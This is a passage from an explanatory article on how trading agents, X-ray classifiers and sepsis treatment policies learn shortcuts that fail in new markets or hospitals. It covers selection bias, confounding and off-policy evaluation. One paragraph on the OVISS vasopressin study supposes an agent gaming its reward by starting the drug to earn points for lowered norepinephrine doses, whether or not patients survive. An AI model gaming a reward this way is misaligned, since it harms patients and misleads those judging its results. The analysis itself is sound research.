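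Researchers have also trained trading policies by reinforcement learning and tested them in later periods. An early example, *Factor Representation and Decision Making in Stock Markets Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained one agent in the rising market of early 2006 and another during the financial crisis. The first developed a risk-seeking strategy and the second a risk-averse one. Both then kept trading without further training.

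In *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) trained four kinds of agent to buy, avoid or bet against Bitcoin. The training data ran to the end of 2022 and included several crashes. But the researchers chose settings and saved versions of the agents by their Sharpe ratio between January 2023 and August 2024, when Bitcoin rose 289%. They then tested the agents on August 2025 to April 2026, when the market was declining.

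| Policy | Sharpe ratio when selected | Sharpe ratio in the test | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 1.95 | −0.87 | −34.3% |
| Deep Q-learning | 2.11 | −0.55 | −23.2% |
| DDPG | 1.87 | 0.23 | +1.6% |
| PPO | 1.58 | −0.85 | −33.8% |
| Policy gradient | 1.43 | −0.33 | −14.5% |

Deep Q-learning had the best score during selection but only the third-best in the test. Neagu and colleagues warn that selection in a rising market may favour policies that simply hold the asset. This is plausible, but the drop from 2.11 to −0.55 is poor evidence for it, because the Sharpe ratio of buying and holding fell even further. All four agents did better than the market in the test. It is hard to conclude more from one asset and one falling period.

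The reward in this experiment was the agent's return minus the market's. Neagu and colleagues show that because the agent cannot affect the market's return, subtracting it makes the reward less noisy but does not change the best policy. The agent therefore still had an incentive to hold a rising asset. Removing that incentive would require subtracting an amount that depends on how much the agent holds.

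*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) uses PPO to train portfolios meant to be independent of the market, and reports near-zero correlations with it in several countries. This is evidence against market exposure as the source of the returns, but not against other shortcuts.

### A well-controlled test of transfer

The best-designed study, Tran and Yu's *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?* (2026), covers the narrower task of carrying out an order once someone has decided to place it. A buyer can offer the current best buying price and wait in a queue, or pay the seller's higher price at once. The gap between the two prices is the *spread*. Waiting saves the spread if a seller accepts the offer, but costs more if the price rises first. Tran and Yu trained policies to make this choice at ten points during each order, with a reward equal to minus the cost.

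One study trained policies on 954 Nasdaq stocks over five days in 2019 and tested them unchanged on other stocks, in later years, on cryptocurrencies and on a second exchange. The researchers split the stocks before training and fixed the margin for "equally good" before opening the test data. They froze the policies before the last ten test days on the second exchange had happened.

The main policy measures time in average gaps between trades, order size in average trade sizes, and price in average spreads, all based on the stock's own recent trading. Ten seconds therefore counts as ten units in a stock that trades every second, but only one in a stock that trades every ten seconds. Tran and Yu prove that the same policy is best for two assets if they behave identically in these units and fixed quantities, such as the smallest price step, also match.

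The table compares the costs of a policy trained without data from the test stock or market with those of a policy trained with it. Negative figures mean the policy trained without that data had lower costs.

| Test | Difference in cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,964 unseen stocks, 2020–21 | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| 2,629 unseen stocks, 2025–26 | −0.001 | 0.015 |
| Second exchange, last ten days | −0.006 | 0.020 |
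| Cryptocurrency pairs, 2024–26 | −0.011 | 0.10 |

(The unit is spreads per share, except for cryptocurrencies, where it is the typical price movement per trade. The figure for the second exchange weights every order equally. Weighting every stock equally gives a much less certain result.)

These small differences look like strong evidence of transfer, but Tran and Yu show that they are weak evidence by themselves. Each test stock supplied only about one part in 2,000 of the comparison policy's data, so that policy barely adapted to it. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the stock's own data can add at most

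2 × ε × κ × E

to the difference, where ε is the stock's share of the data, E is what the policy could still save on that stock, and κ depends on the shape of the cost function. If κ were 10, the comparison would reveal at most 1% of the possible saving. Policies that used seconds and cents showed a difference of just −0.001 in 2020–21, although they cost 0.017 more than policies in the stock's own units.

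A copy trained in the target regime is therefore a useful control only if much of its training data comes from there. Tran and Yu also trained policies on single stocks. These cost 0.085 more than the general policy, probably because five days of data from one stock are too little to learn from. Giving the general policy the stock's history did not help. These results support the claim of transfer better than the small differences do.

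When Tran and Yu trained a policy only on stocks with medium spreads, it did 0.019 worse on stocks outside that range, which exceeds the margin. The simulation replays past orders, so the market never reacts to the agent's actions.

### When the core features change

An order queue works much the same way in 2026 as it did in 2019, which may be why a policy for carrying out orders transfers so well. The signals that predict prices are less durable. *Predicting Factor Decay* (2026) studied how well the returns of one group of stocks predict those of another. In one case, the market's power to predict the relative performance of small companies had a half-life of 2.4 years, so less than a quarter would remain after five years. Another relation was highly significant in calm markets before 2008 and undetectable afterwards.

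Under concept shift, the relationship between a signal and returns changes. An agent that correctly learned the signal in 2019 may then lose money in 2024 even if it never relied on a shortcut, just as the antibiotic rule failed at the second hospital. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) notes that a trained policy can keep exploiting relationships that no longer exist. This failure looks the same as shortcut learning when only the returns are examined.

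Without running the agent, developers can measure whether the signal still predicts returns in the new period. If it does and the agent fails anyway, a shortcut becomes more likely. If the signal no longer predicts returns, developers can show the agent the signal's recent failures, like the resistance figures in the hospital example, and see whether the agent adapts. An agent meant to work across many periods may need the ability to adapt more than any particular signal, since there may be no fixed rule that predicts prices in all of them.

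## Hospitals other than the training hospital

Diseases vary less between hospitals than price signals do between decades, with exceptions such as local antibiotic resistance, so there is more reason to suspect a shortcut when a medical system fails at a new hospital. The clearest cases come from image classifiers trained on labelled X-rays, not by reinforcement learning. Treatment policies trained by reinforcement learning are much harder to test, because researchers can't simply let them treat patients at a second hospital.

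### X-ray classifiers that recognised where an image came from

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported programs that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained classifiers the same way. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection taken largely from scientific publications, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

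The classifiers did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained classifiers on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These classifiers also did well on new images from their own sources and poorly on images from the other sources. The Spanish images were apparently still not uniform enough, since the negative ones came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods.

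The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models' performance also dropped, so the size of the network was not the cause. The task might also have changed, because published X-rays tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

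The drop did not show which cues the classifiers had used. Maps of influential regions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Such maps can mislead, as they did with the Pong agents, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image and rose by an even larger factor for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect.

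The classifiers kept half of their performance on the images from Spain, but even that half was partly due to shortcuts. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both collections, and the classifiers relied on position. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease. They consider an external test insufficient by itself because shortcuts like this one can transfer to the new data.

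### Estimating the loss without a second hospital

Developers often have no data from another hospital. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate how much performance a model will lose at other hospitals, using only the training hospital's data. They scramble each example, for instance by shuffling the pixels of an X-ray or the letters and words of a medical note, and train a second model on the result. Shuffling destroys anatomy and meaning but preserves overall properties such as the proportion of dark pixels, which often depend on the scanner. If the second model still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using those properties.

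The method measures performance as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The estimate for a new hospital is

P_est = P_source − P_shuffled + 0.5,

where P_source is the ordinary model's score on new patients from the training source and P_shuffled is the score of the model trained on scrambled data. The table shows five of the eleven pairs of datasets. (Rounding explains the small departures from the formula.)

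| Task | Training source | Scrambled data | Estimate for a new source | Actual score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions in chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COVID-19 in chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Abnormal lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Readmission, from discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heart conditions in electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

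On average, the score on the training source overestimated the score on the new source by 0.20, while the estimate was 0.04 too low. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in the 0.04 average, but the mean absolute error is still only about 0.05.

The method treats everything that survives shuffling as a shortcut, but some of this information may be medically useful. In the electrocardiogram test, for example, one of the conditions was thickened heart muscle, which often raises the recorded voltages, and shuffling leaves those values intact. The method can also miss shortcuts. Shuffling an X-ray destroys the letter in its corner, so a model that relied on the letter's shape would seem to be using legitimate structure. The estimate is a useful warning when no second hospital is available, but it can't replace testing at one.

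### Learning to treat sepsis from records

Most reinforcement learning research on hospital treatment trains agents on past records, because an agent that learned by trial and error could harm patients. In this approach, called *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent never acts during training and learns only from what doctors did and what happened next.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the standard case. Doctors must repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and how much of a *vasopressor*, a drug that raises blood pressure. Too little of either can leave organs short of blood. Too much fluid can cause respiratory failure, and too much vasopressor can harm the heart.

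Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained an agent on 21,189 intensive care stays at one Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps:

- The *state* is one of 200 groups of patients with similar measurements and recent treatment.
- The *action* is one of 30 combinations of fluid volume and vasopressor dose.
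- The *reward* is +1 if the patient leaves hospital alive, −1 if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step.

The agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, which satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here p(s′ | s, a) is how often state s′ followed action a in state s in the records, r is the reward, γ is the weight on later rewards, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent recommends the action with the highest value.

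### How doctors' habits create a shortcut

The sickest patients get the most treatment and also die most often. If a state contains both very ill and less ill patients, high doses will correlate with death in the records even if they save lives.

Suppose that one state contains 200 patients, half of them severely ill in a way the agent's measurements don't capture. (The figures are invented.)

| Patients | Deaths on a low dose | Deaths on a high dose |
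|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both groups together | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The high dose reduces deaths in both groups. But the agent has only the last row, so it recommends the low dose and predicts that 18% of patients will die. If doctors followed this advice for everyone, 10% of the less ill and 50% of the severely ill would die, or 30% overall, compared with the 25.5% who died under the doctors' own decisions.

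The low dose is a cue because, in these records, it mostly indicates that a patient was less ill to begin with. This resembles policy confounding, where an agent's habits create correlations in its own data, but here the doctors' habits create them.

Liu and colleagues found that this bias pushes agents away from aggressive treatment. To reduce it, they grouped patients by the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment, severity and outcome. The new states still mixed patients in septic shock (dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis) with other patients, but less often. With these states, the agent's recommendations for patients in shock included the largest fluid volumes more often than doctors' treatment did, but the highest vasopressor doses less often.

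The correction was probably incomplete. By the method's estimate, never giving vasopressors and always giving the least fluid was not significantly worse than the doctors' treatment. The agent also rejected 69.9% of the doctors' decisions with 99% confidence. That confidence reflects only random variation in the sample of patients, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation cannot detect bias in the records.

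Their study covered one hospital, so it did not test whether the shortcut would still appear to work at another. In the invented example, it would wherever doctors have the same habits. A second hospital that also gives most of its severely ill patients the high dose would have much the same bottom row, and its records would seem to confirm the agent's advice. If that hospital had instead chosen doses by tossing a coin, its records would show 30% deaths on the low dose and 22.5% on the high one, which would expose the shortcut. This test therefore needs a second hospital that treats its patients differently, not just one with a different building, equipment and patients.

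Missing data can cause the same behaviour in another way. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes learned policies that recommended minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated an option with almost no data above one with bad outcomes. Restricting the agent to treatments that doctors have tried often enough on similar patients is a better remedy than dividing patients into finer groups, which would not fix the problem.

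### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

A developer can run a bug-fixing agent on a new codebase and count the bugs it fixes, but a second hospital usually supplies only records of what its own doctors did. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy.

One common approach, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. The estimated value of the policy is

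V = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ,

where N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the total reward for patient n. The weight wₙ is a product over all the decisions in that patient's stay:

wₙ = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ).

If the new policy recommends only one action at each decision, one disagreement with the doctor makes the product zero and the patient drops out of the estimate. If doctors choose the recommended action 70% of the time and a stay involves 13 decisions, only about 1% of patients (0.7¹³) will receive the recommended action at every decision, and each will count about a hundred times.

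The losses were even greater in Gottesman and colleagues' study, which used sepsis records from the same Boston hospital. An average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatment the learned policy recommended. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

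These estimates can favour obviously bad policies. With one standard method, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform every other policy, because the only patients who counted were those who had needed neither. Another method, which predicts outcomes with a model built from the records, put the learned policy's value at about 70, although saving every patient would have been worth only about 50 with stays of average length.

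The learned policy was also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the patients into 100 states, then repeated the grouping four times with the same patients and algorithm but different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

Records from a larger second hospital would include more matching patients and so reduce the random error. They would not remove the bias from unrecorded differences in severity, because importance sampling assumes that the states include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

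### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe it as demonstrating that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from intensive care data. According to Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, its developers grouped the patients in 500 ways and learned a policy from each grouping. They then estimated each policy's value with a form of importance sampling and kept the policy whose 95% confidence interval had the highest lower limit.

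Using the lower limit penalises uncertain estimates, but the best of 500 policies is still likely to be somewhat overrated, as is the best of ten saved versions of an agent. Testing the chosen policy on another hospital's records removes that selection bias. The original 2018 paper on the AI Clinician included such a test, and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended.

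Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that this pattern can appear whether or not a policy is any good. They plotted mortality against the difference between recommended and actual doses for three policies: one they had trained, one that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anyone. For all three, mortality was lowest where the doses agreed, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Severely ill patients receive unusually high doses, which are far from almost any recommendation. This happens in other hospitals too, so an external test of this kind could miss the shortcut.

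Doctors can also check a policy's doses. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020), three intensive care consultants reviewed the records of ten patients and entered the doses they would give, with a range of uncertainty. The AI Clinician's vasopressor doses fell outside all three consultants' ranges at 23% of the points they assessed, compared with 3% for the doses actually given. For fluids, the AI Clinician did slightly better than the original doctors (10% against 13%).

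The percentages suggest about 30 assessed points, so the vasopressor result is roughly seven doses against one. It also doesn't prove that the seven were wrong, since a policy has to depart from what doctors accept at times to improve on their decisions. But the check doesn't depend on past deaths, so confounding by severity can't distort it in the same way. Unlike a single estimated value, it can also show which patients a policy would undertreat.

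### Newer policies tested on several hospitals' records

Researchers still commonly test policies on records from other hospitals. For example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on a Boston database and validated it on one covering many American hospitals (*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*).

The most prominent recent case is OVISS, a 2025 study of when to give vasopressin, usually a second vasopressor after norepinephrine, to patients in septic shock. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) review it in detail in *ABC'S of AI*. The study included more than 14,000 patients and validated its policy on three outside datasets. It projected that following the policy would reduce the odds of death by 19% (95% interval 9% to 27%). According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine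 and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026), the policy favoured starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors typically waited until the dose reached 0.37.

This policy recommends earlier treatment, so it has not simply learned to avoid intervention, but it could have learned another shortcut. The data did not include when patients received antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Early vasopressin will look beneficial in any hospital where the teams that start it early also give antibiotics quickly. Murray and colleagues report that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole projected benefit if it had a fairly modest association (a risk ratio of 1.46) with both vasopressin use and death.

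The reward could also encourage a shortcut that would work at every hospital. The agent lost 20 points if a patient died but gained 1 point whenever the norepinephrine dose fell. Randomised trials show that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the need for drugs such as norepinephrine, but the evidence that they save lives is weak. An agent could therefore gain points by starting vasopressin whether or not it helped the patient survive. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with rewards whose total can never exceed the penalty for death.

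The way researchers prepare records can also distort both training and testing. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had altered the timing of their data, typically by averaging it over fixed periods. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises at 10:20 and a nurse increases the insulin at 10:35. If the data is in two-hour blocks and each decision is paired with measurements from the previous block, the insulin increase will seem to come before the rise. In real intensive care records, more than 70% of the insulin changes that followed a high or low reading fell in the same block as that reading, so they appeared to come before it.

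To measure the consequences, Frost and colleagues trained agents to control insulin in simulated patients with diabetes. They could then compare each policy's estimated value with its actual results on new patients, which they could not do in a real hospital. Agents trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that generated their data, yet off-policy evaluation on data in fixed blocks predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. With the original timing, the estimates were reasonably accurate. The simulator is simpler than a ward and its decision times were random, so the size of the error may differ in real hospitals. But testing on a second hospital's records would not reveal the problem if researchers divided them into the same blocks.

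Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on past records, two used simulations, and only three tested their policies prospectively on patients. For the 45 that used only past records, a good result at a new hospital is valid only under assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the records. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) says that one of these assumptions, the absence of unmeasured confounding, rarely holds.

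A randomised trial breaks the link between severity and treatment. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a low threshold (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine or its equivalent) or a high one (0.4), with each hospital using both strategies at different times. The trial compares two fixed rules, but its records could provide a much better test of a learned policy. Because chance determines which strategy a hospital uses in each period, patients who receive vasopressin early should be about as ill, on average, as those who receive it late. A policy that had merely learned which patients doctors treat early would lose its advantage in these records.
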